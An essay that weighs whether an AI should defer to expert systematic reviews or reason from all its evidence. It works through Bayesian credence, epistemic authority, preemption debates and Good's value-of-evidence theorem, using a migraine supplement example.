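# Should an AI Defer to Expert Reviews or Reason from All Its Evidence?

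## What it means for an AI to defer to a review

To defer to a source is to accept its conclusion on a question because that source reached it. People often defer to doctors, engineers and historians, mostly because working out the answer alone would take years. In medicine and several other fields, experts often publish their conclusions as a systematic review (a review, for short), in which a team searches for, selects and weighs the studies on a question, and often pools their results.

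An AI asked a question that an expert review covers has often read the review, and it may also have read a good deal that the reviewers did not. It can adopt their verdict or form its own from everything it knows. Philosophers have argued for years about the same choice for humans. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (Jarczewski, 2025) frames it as the question of whether experts' opinions bind us. Some philosophers hold that an authority's verdict replaces your own reasons, a view called preemption. Others appeal to the total-evidence requirement, which says that a belief should rest on all the relevant evidence you have.

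Suppose a user with frequent migraines asks an AI whether a certain supplement prevents attacks. Reviewers have pooled eight trials and found no clear effect. The AI knows of two more trials that are not in the review, and in both, people who took the supplement had fewer attacks than people who took a placebo. What should the AI believe, and what should it tell the user?

### How reviewers reach a verdict

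Cochrane, the largest producer of health care reviews, publishes a handbook on how to make them. Its chapter *Starting a review* (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024) describes the steps. A team first writes a protocol that fixes the question, the kinds of study that count and the planned analysis, ideally before anyone on the team knows what the studies found. The team then searches for every study that fits, including unpublished ones and ones in other languages. At least two people, working independently, decide which studies to include and extract the data. They assess each study for risk of bias, for example from a flaw in how a trial assigned patients to groups. Then they combine the results, often by meta-analysis, a weighted average in which more precise trials usually count for more. They also grade how certain the whole body of evidence is.

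The AI's two trials may be missing from the review for several innocent reasons. They may be too new, since a full review often takes more than two years from the publication of its protocol, according to Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues (2024) in *Introduction*, another chapter of the handbook. They may also have been excluded deliberately. Reviewers following the handbook set their criteria for including and excluding studies in advance, which Cochrane (2024) treats as one of the features that separate a systematic review from an ordinary narrative one, and a review of adults would exclude a trial in teenagers. Or the search may have missed them. Bravo-Soto, Montalva-Romero and Brignardello-Petersen (2023), in *Are there missing randomized trials in Cochrane systematic reviews*, point out that reviews of the same question can include different trials, and they planned to check 150 Cochrane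 reviews for trials that other reviewers had found. Even an eligible trial can be left out of the pooled average if its report omits the necessary figures.

If the trials came out after the review's search, the reviewers never weighed them, so the trials are fully unshared evidence. If the reviewers looked at the trials and left them out for a reason, the AI needs to know that reason before it treats them as new evidence.

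The verdict summarises the studies that the team had found by the date of its search and that met its rules for inclusion. It covers both the size of an effect and the certainty of the evidence for it, which are easy to confuse. Cochrane's *Reporting results in CKT reviews* (2017), guidance for kidney and transplant reviews, asks authors to report both, with certainty rated as high, moderate, low or very low. "No clear effect" could therefore mean that large, careful trials found next to nothing, or that the trials were too small to tell and the results fit anything from four fewer attacks a month to one more. Cochrane's *Interpreting statistical significance* warns authors against confusing a lack of evidence of an effect with evidence of no effect.

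An AI that answers "experts have found that it doesn't work" may not be deferring to the review. If the trials the experts reviewed were too small to show whether it works, deferring means staying unsure. Two favourable trials then conflict with the review much less than they first seem to.

### Credence and Bayes' rule

Probability theory helps make precise the question of how far two trials should move the AI. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who is 80% confident of something and so has a credence of 0.8 in it. Odds express the same information as a ratio, so a credence of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1 in favour.

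The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, in the odds form, then takes one multiplication:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

Suppose the AI starts with odds of 1 to 2 that the supplement works, a credence of 0.33. Suppose also that the review's finding of no clear effect is half as likely if the supplement works as if it does nothing. After reading the review, the AI lowers its odds to 1 to 4, a credence of 0.2. It then reads the two extra trials, whose results are each three times as likely if the supplement works as if it does nothing. Its odds rise to 1/4 × 3 × 3, or 9 to 4, a credence of 0.69, so it now thinks the supplement probably works.

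That calculation depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the studies are independent, given whether the claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* states this as a condition for multiplying their ratios. If the two papers describe the same patients, there is only one trial, and the credence stops at 0.43. The second assumption is the ratio of 3, which is a guess. A badly run trial might well report a benefit whether or not there is one, which would put its ratio near 1. With a ratio of 1.2 for both trials, the credence ends at 0.26.

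Nobody can read an exact likelihood ratio off a trial report. Upper and lower bounds are often easier to defend, and the encyclopedia's entry allows for them, but here the bounds of 1.2 and 3 leave the AI's probability anywhere between 0.26 and 0.69. To apply the rule, which is not in dispute, the AI needs to judge well how much the trials are worth, and reviewers train to make that kind of judgement.

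### Authorities and experts

Under the definition in *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022), whether the reviewers are an authority for the AI depends on both parties. A source is an epistemic authority for you, in a given domain, at a given time and for a given goal, when you correctly believe that it is substantially better placed than you to reach that goal.

Each part of the definition limits when a source counts as an authority. The domain matters because the reviewers are authorities on trials of migraine treatments, but not on, say, whether the user can afford the supplement. The time matters because authority can lapse. If a doctor whose advice was always sound suddenly prescribes 4,000 pills a day, the patient should stop treating that doctor as an authority. The goal matters because one source may be better at getting the facts right and another at helping people understand them. "Substantially"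 rules out near ties. In Jäger's example, someone who is right 80% of the time would not normally be an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

The belief must also be true. If believing were enough, a system could turn any website into an authority by trusting it. The role of recognition is contested. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, replies to Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik, who hold that nobody has expert authority unless the non-expert public regards them as an expert. For an AI choosing its sources, Jäger's combination seems more useful, since it requires both that the source has a real advantage and that the system has recognized it.

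Jäger writes mainly about individuals but thinks much of the account also applies to groups, and a review team is a group. The published review has authority too, though it arguably gets that authority from the people who wrote it.

An expert is different from an authority. Jäger cites the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who defines an expert as someone who has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a domain than most people do, and a large number of true ones in absolute terms. Being an expert therefore depends on how someone compares with the general public, not with the person asking. A grandmother can be an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe without being an expert on fish, while an expert on migraine is not an authority for a colleague who knows just as much.

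*Expert authority and its assessment* adds that authority is more specific than expertise, because whether a person has authority on a particular question depends on how well-founded their belief about that question is. In the migraine case, reviewers who missed two trials are still experts on migraine treatments, but it is much less obvious that they are still an authority for this AI on this supplement.

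### Two kinds of defeater

*Justification and Defeat* (Pollock, 1994) distinguishes two ways new information can weaken a belief. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the belief, and it leaves open whether the belief is true.

Baker-Hytch and Benton, in *Defeatism Defeated*, set the usual example in a factory. You watch red-looking widgets go by on a conveyor belt and conclude that they are red. Then an employee tells you that red lights are shining on them. White widgets would look red under those lights too, so their look no longer tells you much about their colour. You still have no reason to think that they are not red. (Had the employee shown you an order for a thousand white widgets, you would have had one, and that would be a rebutting defeater.)

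On the standard picture, the news about the lights should return your credence that the widgets are red to roughly what it was before you looked. Baker-Hytch and Benton think this picture faces a problem. If your evidence includes the fact that the widgets are red, the probability that they are red is already 1, and no news about lighting can lower it. If your evidence is only that they look red, it cannot favour "they are red" over "they are not red but look it", because the second hypothesis makes it at least as probable that they look red.

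Their target is a theory of knowledge, and a system that works with credences can handle the problem. It gives the trick-lighting story little credence because the story was improbable to begin with. But the same point applies to reviews. You would expect a finding of no clear effect if the supplement does nothing, and also if it works and the reviewers pooled the studies badly. Only prior trust in the reviewers' methods makes bad pooling unlikely.

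### What the AI may have of its own

Beyond the verdict itself, an AI may bring four kinds of information to the question, and each bears differently on whether to defer.

The AI may have its own reading of the shared evidence. Suppose it has gone through the same eight trials and agrees with the reviewers. If it now lowers its odds a second time because of their review, the odds fall from 1:4 to 1:8, a credence of 0.11, only because it counted the eight trials twice. Jäger doubts that the charge of double counting is so easy to establish in general, because the fact that an authority reached your conclusion partly from your reason is different from the reason itself and may add support. That is a fair point, but this fact adds only some assurance that the trials support the conclusion, which is worth far less than eight new trials. If the AI and the reviewers read the trials differently,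 the weight of the AI's own reading depends on which of them reads trials better. If the reviewers are much better at it, the AI's reading should count for little.

The AI can think the reviewers better judges than itself in every respect and still change its view because of the two extra trials, if the reviewers' verdict did not take those trials into account. But it can be hard to be sure what the reviewers considered. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully calculated that he should cross a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him that 5,500 was enough and changed the route as well, without giving a reason. It is unclear whether the instructor had considered the trainee's calculations, though Jäger thinks the story suggests he had not. An AI can usually find out more than the trainee could, since it can check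 the review's search date, its criteria and often a list of the studies it excluded.

The AI may also find arguments or errors that the reviewers overlooked. Suppose they entered one trial's standard error where its standard deviation belonged. The standard error is much smaller, so the trial looks far more precise than it was and dominates the average. This error is an undercutting defeater, because it weakens the review's support for its verdict without giving the AI any reason to think that the supplement works. If the error removes that support completely, and the AI has no other evidence, its credence should return to the 0.33 it held before reading the review. But the AI may be wrong about the error, and experts who pooled the data that way deliberately may have had a good reason.

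Finally, the AI may know something about how reliable the reviewers are. This is higher-order evidence, which concerns how well someone has judged the evidence and is not directly about migraines. Lasserson and colleagues explain that Cochrane does not allow companies with an interest in the outcome to fund its reviews. If the AI discovered that such a company had funded another organisation's review, it would have a reason to give that review's verdict less weight. Jäger reports the philosopher Thomas Grundmann's list of checks that even a layperson can make on a supposed authority: whether other authorities disagree, whether the reasoning contains logical mistakes, and whether the claim implies something known to be false in another field. Higher-order evidence can also favour deference, as when a team has a long record of verdicts that later trials confirmed.

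One discovery can belong to more than one of these kinds. The two missing trials are evidence about the supplement, and if they were published long before the search date and met the review's criteria, they are also evidence that the search was poor. An AI that treats them only as evidence about the supplement will trust the rest of the review too much.

### What to believe and what to tell the user

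None of this yet settles what the AI should say. Pollock insists on separating reasoning about what to believe from reasoning about what to do. If the evidence for two picnic sites is tied, a person can pick one at random. But a doctor with tied evidence for two diseases should not pick one at random and treat it, since both diseases might be mild if left alone and the wrong treatment might make the patient much worse. The state of belief is the same in both cases, but the right action differs because the consequences of a wrong choice differ.

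Telling people things is also an action, and Jäger quotes the philosopher Michael Welbourne's remark that anyone who does it "assumes the mantle of authority" to that extent. Some philosophers hold, and others dispute, that telling someone something invites them to take the speaker's word and stop checking. A user who cannot read a clinical trial is likely to do so. An AI that flatly says the supplement works has therefore taken on the role of an authority, the same role it was deciding whether to give the reviewers.

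An AI with a credence of 0.69 that the supplement helps can report that reviewers found no clear effect, that two trials outside the review found a benefit, and that it leans towards thinking the supplement helps. This reports the review's verdict accurately without adopting it. How much the AI should press its own view depends on what the user means to do. If the supplement is cheap and harmless, a credence of 0.69 is enough to say it may be worth trying, but if the user plans to give up a prescribed drug for it, the same credence is a reason to tell them to talk to their doctor first.

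## The case for replacing one's own reasons with an authority's verdict

Suppose the AI in the migraine case has read only the eight trials that the reviewers pooled, and finds them a little more encouraging than the reviewers did. Defenders of preemption hold that the reviewers' verdict gives the AI a reason to believe their conclusion and that, once the AI knows the verdict, it should give its own reading no weight.

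### From commands to beliefs

The idea began with the philosopher of law Joseph Raz, who wanted to explain how obeying a command could be rational. As McMyler (2014) explains in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, Raz held that a command gives someone both a reason to do something and a reason not to act on certain considerations against it. For example, a driver might stop at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing the delay against the price of a ticket. The driver may still think about those considerations, and even conclude that the light serves no purpose at that hour, as long as they stop.

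Raz thought such obedience makes sense when it helps you do what you already have reason to do. Under his "normal justification thesis", someone has authority over you if you are likely to do better by following their directives than by working things out yourself. He later applied this to expert advice, which he thought you benefit from only if you let it "pre-empt" your own assessment of the evidence.

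The philosopher Linda Zagzebski developed the full version for belief in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argues that an authority's belief gives you a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". You may treat someone as an authority when you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by trying to work it out yourself. You still know your other reasons, but you do not count them.

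In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, Keren accepts preemption but thinks Zagzebski took too much from the theory of commands. A law to drive on the left gives people a reason to do so that they didn't have before. Authorities on what to believe, such as reviewers, can at most pass on good reasons they already have. If the reviewers had no good evidence that the supplement fails, their verdict gives the AI only a misleading reason to think it does.

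Keren also objects to the standard for deferring. The best available way of forming a belief may still be a bad one, even though nobody can blame you for taking the best available action. He imagines ignorant Al, who is very likely to get a question wrong, and a sophomore, Sue, who is slightly less likely to. Al will do a little better by believing Sue, but that does not justify him in believing her. Zagzebski noticed this problem and granted that her test needs a further condition, but did not say what it is. Keren proposes that you must be justified in thinking that the authority has good reasons for its belief. That seems right, and it means that an AI cannot defer to a review merely because its own judgement is worse. It also needs grounds for thinking that the trials and methods behind the review are sound.

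McMyler doubts that the idea transfers to belief at all. A person can refrain from acting on a consideration, so there can be reasons to do so. But evidence bears on whether a claim is true, and he cannot find a question of that form that a "reason not to believe for a reason" would bear on. The objection is serious for anyone who adopts Raz's whole account, but much less so for a version of preemption that relies on undercutting defeaters, which every theory of evidence needs anyway.

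### The track-record argument

Raz's main argument uses the example of someone deciding whether to sell shares on the advice of a financial expert. All he knows about the expert is that she is right more often than he is. If he forms his own opinion and then gives hers extra weight, he will still sometimes overrule her. Raz argues that he can match her record only if he never overrules her.

Suppose expert reviewers and an AI answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about treatments. The reviewers get 80 right, the AI gets 65 right, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 41 questions, and the reviewers will be right on 28 of those and the AI on 13. If the AI overrules the reviewers on ten of the 41, with no way to tell which ones it got right, it should expect between three and four fewer correct answers than if it had followed them every time.

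Zagzebski supports the argument with experiments in which rats outperform people. A light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest, and the subject has to guess the next colour. People tend to guess green about 75% of the time, so they are right about 62.5% of the time. Rats always pick green and are right 75% of the time.

One of several objections to the argument comes from Lackey (2018), who points out in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* that you can always follow an expert without discarding your own reasons. You could keep them and give the expert's word so much weight that it always outweighs them. Grundmann replies in *Facing Epistemic Authorities* that the weight has to reflect how much more reliable the expert is, and can't be chosen just because it produces the desired result. In his example, an authority has a credence of 0.55 in some claim, and a layperson with a credence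 of 0.1 gives the authority's credence twice the weight of their own. The weighted average is 0.4, so the layperson ends up disbelieving something that the better judge believes.

Averaging is only one way of combining two credences, so the example proves less than it might seem to. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* makes an argument that doesn't depend on averaging. Giving the expert's verdict enough weight could guarantee that you share the expert's yes or no, but any other evidence that counts at all will still move your credence a little away from the expert's.

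Lackey also proposes policies that should work better than always deferring, such as following the expert except when you are certain that the expert is wrong. Hexsel answers that laypeople are often certain because they know so little about the field. How well the policy works therefore depends on how reliable that certainty is. Researchers can measure this for an AI by checking how often it is right when it is sure that a review is wrong.

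Keren's objection seems to me the most damaging one, because it shows that the argument fails on its own terms. 

Someone who has to sell or keep shares has two options, since not deciding amounts to keeping them. A believer has three, because it is also possible to suspend judgement. Suppose the AI suspends judgement on the 41 questions where it and the reviewers disagree. It then holds 59 beliefs, of which 52 are true and 7 false, whereas constant deference would have given it 80 true beliefs and 20 false ones. It has given up 28 true beliefs to avoid 13 false ones, which is a good trade if errors are bad enough. (The gain shrinks if the AI and the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, as they may well do when they read the same trials.)

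Like the shareholder, the user deciding whether to take the supplement has to choose, but the AI can say that the evidence is unclear. Raz's argument therefore works better as advice to the user than as a rule for what the AI should believe, though the philosopher Sofia Bokros has reworked it in terms of the expected accuracy of degrees of belief.

Raz also explicitly assumed that "there is no other relevant information available". An AI that knows of two trials the reviewers never saw has other relevant information, so the argument does not require it to ignore those trials.

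### Counting a study twice

Another argument for setting your own reasons aside is that the authority has already used them. Suppose reviewers are 70% confident that a treatment works, which is odds of 7 to 3, and one of the studies behind that figure has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the AI reads this study, finds it persuasive and doubles the odds to 14 to 3, or about 82%, it counts the study twice.

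The AI counted the study twice. Without it, the reviewers' odds would have been 7 to 6, a credence of about 54%. The study raised their credence to 70%, and the AI then used the same study to raise its own credence again. If the study had been new, and independent of the earlier ones given whether the treatment works, 14 to 3 would have been the correct odds. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so the AI cannot tell whether it is making a mistake without finding out which studies the reviewers used.

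Reviewers usually rate certainty in words rather than percentages, which makes it easier to count the same evidence twice. An AI might read that the evidence is of moderate certainty, look through the trials, find them convincing and report high certainty, without noticing that the reviewers' rating already took those trials into account.

Jäger reports a counterargument from the philosopher Katherine Dormandy that a verdict and another reason together support a claim better than the verdict alone. That is true if the verdict does not already reflect the other reason. But if the AI knows that the reviewers used the study, and trusts how they weighed it, then 70% already accounts for the study and is the right credence.

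But the double-counting argument does not by itself establish preemption. It shows that the AI should not add its own reading of a study to the reviewers' reading, but not which of the two it should keep. An AI that agrees with the reviewers could also avoid double counting by keeping its own reading and ignoring theirs. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, credits this objection to Peter Brössel and replies that keeping the expert's judgement is safer, since a layperson who reads the evidence correctly may have done so by luck. This reply depends on the expert being the better judge, which the double-counting argument cannot show.

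### The verdict as an undercutting defeater

Grundmann and Jan Constantin base their version of preemption on that difference in skill. In the factory example, learning about the red lights made the widgets' red appearance useless as evidence of their colour. They think an authority's verdict undermines your own assessment of the evidence in much the same way. It gives you reason to think that someone more skilled has already assessed everything you have, so if you reach a different conclusion, you have probably made a mistake.

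In Grundmann's example, a pupil named Sara learns that Einstein denied that any two events are either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience suggests that they are. But she can work out that Einstein knew about everyday experience too, and that he was far better than she is at judging what it shows about physics. If she let her experience shift her even slightly from his view, she would have reason to regard her new judgement as worse.

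Put in terms of the AI and the review, his argument has two premises:

1. If the AI counts evidence that the reviewers considered in addition to their verdict, its judgement will differ from theirs.
2. If its judgement differs from theirs for this reason, it is most likely irrational.

It follows that counting such evidence again will most likely make the AI's judgement irrational. The first premise is hard to deny for credences, because evidence with any weight changes them. The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Grundmann defends it by arguing that a layperson who departs from the expert's view has probably counted something twice, relied on something the expert knows to be false or irrelevant, or weighed the evidence incorrectly.

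He also says when the second premise holds. It holds only if the AI has:

- no reason to think that it has evidence from the field that the reviewers do not share,
- no reason to think that the reviewers relied on considerations from outside their field,
- no reason to think that the evidence allows more than one equally rational answer.

Grundmann expects that laypeople facing experts will typically meet these conditions, which is plausible for a patient talking to a doctor. An AI using expert reviews will fail to meet them more often. It may have read trials published after the review's search date. The reviewers may have advised against a treatment partly because of its price, on which trial experts have no special authority. Two careful teams can also read the same trials and disagree about whether the certainty of the evidence is low or moderate, perhaps without either being irrational.

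The condition about unshared evidence matters most here. Grundmann says that an expert's verdict does not preempt evidence you have reason to think the expert did not consider. Hexsel defends a slightly narrower form of the view and includes the same exemption in its definition. Under that definition, learning an authority's credence gives you a reason to adopt it, and screens off each piece of your evidence from the field unless you have reason to believe the authority ignored that piece.

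The most developed form of preemption allows an AI to use trials that the reviewers missed. Suppose the migraine reviewers put the odds that the supplement works at 1 to 4. On this view, the AI should adopt those odds without adding its own reading of the eight trials. It may then use the two new trials, and if each has a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds become 9 to 4. A defender of total evidence could do the same calculation. The AI still has to judge how good the two trials are, which the reviewers would probably do better but have not done.

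Grundmann's *Facing Epistemic Authorities* makes the exemption harder to claim. On his account, an authority must very likely have considered all your relevant evidence, but he explains that this means the kinds of evidence laypeople have, not every item. This works well for a user whose cousin stopped having migraines after taking the supplement, since reviewers know that such stories exist and why they prove little. But it works badly for a randomised trial that came out a year after the reviewers' search, because their having considered trials in general does not make it likely that they considered this one.

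Preemption also applies only within the authority's field, which Grundmann defines by method. An astronomer can predict a comet's return far better than a layperson can, but has no special authority on whether the comet is in the sky once both can see it equally well. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then lose authority even when the layperson looks up and confirms the prediction. That result is awkward, but it concerns only a single proposition. The underlying point is still useful, because reviewers may be much better than an AI at spotting a biased trial but no better at adding up a column of figures.

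### Four thousand pills an hour

Critics worry most about what happens when an authority is badly wrong. Lackey imagines a churchgoer who regards the pastor as an authority on morals and hears him say that women are morally inferior to men. If the pastor's word replaces everything else the churchgoer knows on the subject, it becomes rational to believe him. Lackey thinks the same reasoning would make the beliefs of cults and white supremacists rational, since people raised in such groups may sincerely judge that they do best by trusting the group's teachers. Jäger notes that this problem arises only if believing someone to be an authority is enough to make them one. If an authority must have a real advantage, the cult leader doesn't qualify, although his followers still have no easy way to find that out.

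Zagzebski anticipated this difficulty. In her version of the absurd prescription, a doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. She replies that you surely trust your belief that nobody should take so many pills more than you trust your judgement that this doctor is a good guide to your health. You may therefore stop treating the doctor as an authority, and the doctor's verdict then no longer preempts your own view.

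Lackey finds this reply hard to reconcile with the rest of the theory. To notice that the advice is absurd, you have to compare it with what you know about pills, and preemption was supposed to rule out comparing a verdict with your other evidence. Zagzebski also says we should always follow an identified expert, as the rats follow the green light. If the rule is instead to follow authorities except when you have strong evidence against them, it is hard to distinguish from weighing their verdicts against your other evidence.

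Grundmann is on the other side of the debate, but he also rejects Zagzebski's reply. He argues that a preempted reason has no weight, so it cannot overturn the authority's verdict. Suppose a factory employee tells you that the widgets you see are lit by red lights. Looking at more widgets cannot then show that the employee is wrong, however red they seem. You need evidence independent of your colour vision, such as a second employee telling you that the first was lying. Similarly, in his view, a layperson's medical opinions cannot be the reason for rejecting a doctor's authority.

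His own solution relies on reasons that preemption does not replace, because they come from outside the authority's field. If doctors prescribed 4,000 pills an hour, you would have heard about it, so not having heard is evidence that other doctors disagree with yours. You need no medical knowledge to use that evidence. In another of his cases, five friends split a restaurant bill of €242, and one of them calculates that each owes €450. Anyone can reject that answer without redoing the division, because a share cannot be larger than the whole. An AI could check a review in a similar way. If reviewers report an average effect larger than the effect in any of the trials they averaged, the AI can tell there is a mistake without any expertise in migraine.

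Grundmann considers eight absurd verdicts and finds that such outside reasons are enough to reject six of them. He accepts that believing the other two could be rational in an isolated community. If nobody in the community could know what other doctors prescribe, a patient might rationally believe the doctor about the 4,000 pills. Grundmann adds that, with a life at stake, the patient might need a second opinion before believing the doctor or acting on the advice. He also accepts that the pastor's congregation, if equally isolated, should believe the pastor.

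Grundmann defends this view, which many readers will find too much to accept, by arguing that sounding absurd is poor evidence that an expert's claim is false. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. Switching to the remaining door raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, yet in the studies Grundmann cites about 85% of people refuse to switch. If they rejected whatever seemed obviously false, they would reject a correct proof that switching is better.

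He also concedes in a footnote that full preemption requires strong evidence that the source is an expert, and this concession may matter more than the isolated village. If your evidence is weak or second-hand, the verdict only partly undercuts your own reasons, and you may reject an absurd claim simply because it is absurd. Preemption therefore comes in degrees, and your own reasons lose more force the better you can support your trust in the source.

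Sources can also lie. Lackey describes a gynaecologist who used his medical authority to assault thousands of patients, and argues that preemption would oblige a patient to believe such a doctor when he calls the procedure standard. Hexsel replies that preemption begins only when you learn what the authority thinks, and this doctor does not believe what he is saying. The reply also applies to reviews, since an AI with good reason to think that a sponsor dictated the conclusion has not yet learned what any expert concluded from the trials.

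### An AI that has only re-read the trials

The AI at the start of this discussion had the same eight trials as the reviewers and viewed them slightly more favourably. If it has good evidence that the reviewers read trials better than it does, it should report their verdict at the confidence they gave it, without adjusting the answer towards its own impression. Adding the two readings together would double-count the trials, as already argued, so the AI should keep only the reviewers' reading, because they are more skilled.

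Lackey argued in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) that we should never believe preemptively, and she prefers to think of experts as advisers whose testimony we weigh with everything else. But in this case the adviser has seen everything the AI has seen and is better at judging it. A sensible weight for the AI's own reading would therefore be close to zero, and the answer would be almost the same as under preemption. Jäger describes a moderate camp, including himself, that rejects preemption as a general rule but accepts it where the authority is known to be highly reliable and the person deferring is clueless.

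The two views differ when the reviewers' advantage is real but modest, or when the AI has only thin evidence of it. Under Grundmann's footnote, the AI's own reading then keeps some of its weight, which brings him much closer to Lackey than the titles of their papers suggest. If the AI reads trials as well as the reviewers do, they are not an authority for it, and the argument for preemption does not apply. The debate is still active, and Grundmann (2026) defends preemption at book length in *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*, answering ten common challenges to it.

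One of Lackey's practical worries is that people who rely entirely on an authority may have gathered no evidence of their own, and so won't know what to believe if they ever have to reject that authority. An AI can address this more easily than a person can. It can leave its reading of the eight trials out of its answer but keep a record of it, and go back to that record if the journal later retracts the review.

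Keeping the record also lets the AI check whether it still needs to defer. Grundmann suggests that a layperson should first accept the expert's judgement, then privately practise reasoning from the evidence to see whether they reach the same conclusion. Someone who regularly does so has become an expert too, and can start relying on their own understanding. An AI could do this with thousands of reviews. But the test measures agreement, so an AI that read trials better than the reviewers would sometimes disagree with them and score lower for it. To find out which of them judges better, someone would have to compare the conclusions of both with the results of later, larger trials.

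## The case for using all the evidence one has

Under preemption, an AI that has read the eight migraine trials does not let what it read affect its verdict. This appears to violate the total-evidence requirement, which Schurz traces to a 1950 work by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap.

Several philosophers apply the requirement to experts as well. On their total-evidence view of authority, an expert's verdict is one weighty reason, and you combine it with your others. (Thomas Kelly's "Total Evidence View", which Grundmann, in *How to Respond Rationally to Peer Disagreement*, rejects, concerns disagreement between equals.)

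### Why look at more evidence at all?

In Carnap's theory, a probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence, but the theory doesn't settle which body of evidence to use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap regarded the requirement to use all one's evidence as part of the methodology of induction, which covers how people should apply the logic.

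In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked what justifies using all the evidence one has. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, retells Ayer's example of a bet on a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride, and another given everything you know about the race. Both probabilities are correct for the evidence they are based on. Anyone would rather bet using the probability based on more evidence, but Carnap's inductive logic can't explain why, and it gives no reason to find out more.

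In a 1967 note, the statistician I. J. Good proved that looking at free evidence before you choose never lowers your expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable you think they are. Torsell credits Frank Ramsey with a similar proof in an earlier unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson with a closely related argument in 1931.

Suppose the chance that a treatment works is 0.4. Treating gains 10 if it works and loses 8 if it doesn't, so treating has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 8 = −0.8. Doing nothing is worth 0, so you don't treat. Then someone offers you a free study, which comes out positive 80% of the time if the treatment works and 20% of the time if it doesn't.

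A positive result has a probability of 0.44 (0.32 from cases where the treatment works and 0.12 from cases where it doesn't). It raises your credence that the treatment works to 0.73, and treating is then worth about 5.1. A negative result lowers your credence to 0.14, and you still don't treat. The table splits the value of each policy by result, with each entry multiplied by the probability of that result.

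| Policy | Study positive | Study negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always treat | 2.24 | −3.04 | −0.8 |
| Never treat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat only if positive | 2.24 | 0 | 2.24 |

Looking first is worth 2.24 and choosing blind is worth 0. The general proof works the same way. Write v(a, k) for the probability of result k times the expected utility of option a once you know k. Someone who chooses blind has to take one row of the table and live with its total. Someone who looks first can take the best entry in each column:

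the largest value of [v(a, 1) + v(a, 2) + …] ≤ [largest v(a, 1)] + [largest v(a, 2)] + …

The right-hand side can't be smaller, because the best entry in each column is at least as good as the entry in any given row. The two sides are equal only if a single option is best whatever the result, in which case the study could never have changed your decision. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to taxation, where a government that picks the best tax regime for each state raises total income at least as much as one that imposes a single regime on the whole country.

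The guarantee applies only to the expected outcome. In the example, there is a 12% chance that the study is positive even though the treatment doesn't work. In that case you treat, lose 8, and would have done better not to look at the study.

Good's proof is about gathering new evidence, whereas Carnap's requirement is about using the evidence you already have. Good replied that your existing evidence is like a written record, and that consulting the record is itself an observation. If consulting it takes almost no effort, you should consult all of it. This argument fits an AI quite well, since what it remembers of the migraine literature is roughly such a record, and recalling it takes little computation.

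*Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, however, points out that statisticians often use methods that leave out some of the data because using all of it would be too unwieldy, and takes this as a sign that something is wrong with Carnap's ideal of using all the evidence. The usual Bayesian answer, which Wheeler describes as lore, is that such exceptions always involve a hidden burden in learning. Once you count that burden, you are weighing the benefit of a better choice against the trouble of making it.

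### The assumption that the agent reads the evidence correctly

The theorem needs more than free evidence. Good also assumed that:

- looking doesn't change how well any of the options will turn out,
- the agent has consistent credences and picks the option with the highest expected utility,
- the agent learns exactly which of the possible results occurred,
- the agent expects to update by Bayes' rule once it knows the result.

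Each of these can fail. For example, a patient who reads that a pill rarely works may get less relief from it, so looking at the evidence changes the outcome. Schwarz calls the general conclusion "clearly false" in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*.

The assumption about updating matters most for the question of deference. Ahmed and Salow call it essential to the proof and cite work by the economist John Geanakoplos, who showed that free information can hurt people who process it badly, for example by taking it at face value, forgetting some of it or thinking wishfully. In the treatment example, a reader who finds something encouraging in every study will choose treatment whatever the result. That policy is worth −0.8, so this reader would do better not to read the study.

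Ahmed and Salow go further, describing a case in which even someone who updates correctly should refuse to look. A clock has no markings and one hand, which can point to any of 60 positions. A glance narrows the hand's position only to the true one and its two neighbours. For 60 cents, you can buy a bet that pays $1 if the position is even, or one that pays $1 if it is odd. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of those are even, so you become two-thirds confident of "even" and buy a losing bet. You would also buy a losing bet if the hand were at any other position. You could avoid this if you knew exactly which three positions your glance had left open, since the middle one is always right, but Ahmed and Salow argue that a blurred glance doesn't give you that knowledge. Other philosophers dispute this. An AI with a vague impression that some trials "look fairly good" may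 be in a similar position, because it can't tell exactly what information produced the impression.

Defenders of deference challenge this assumption. Suppose reviewers have already read the study and reported its result correctly. Acting on their report is worth 2.24. If the AI then reads the study perfectly, it gains nothing, because it learns only what it already knew. If it misreads one result in ten, in either direction, and acts on its own reading, its policy is worth 0.9 × 2.24 − 0.1 × 3.04, or about 1.71. So Good's theorem does not guarantee a benefit from reading evidence that better readers have already processed, and an imperfect reader that trusts itself over them will do worse.

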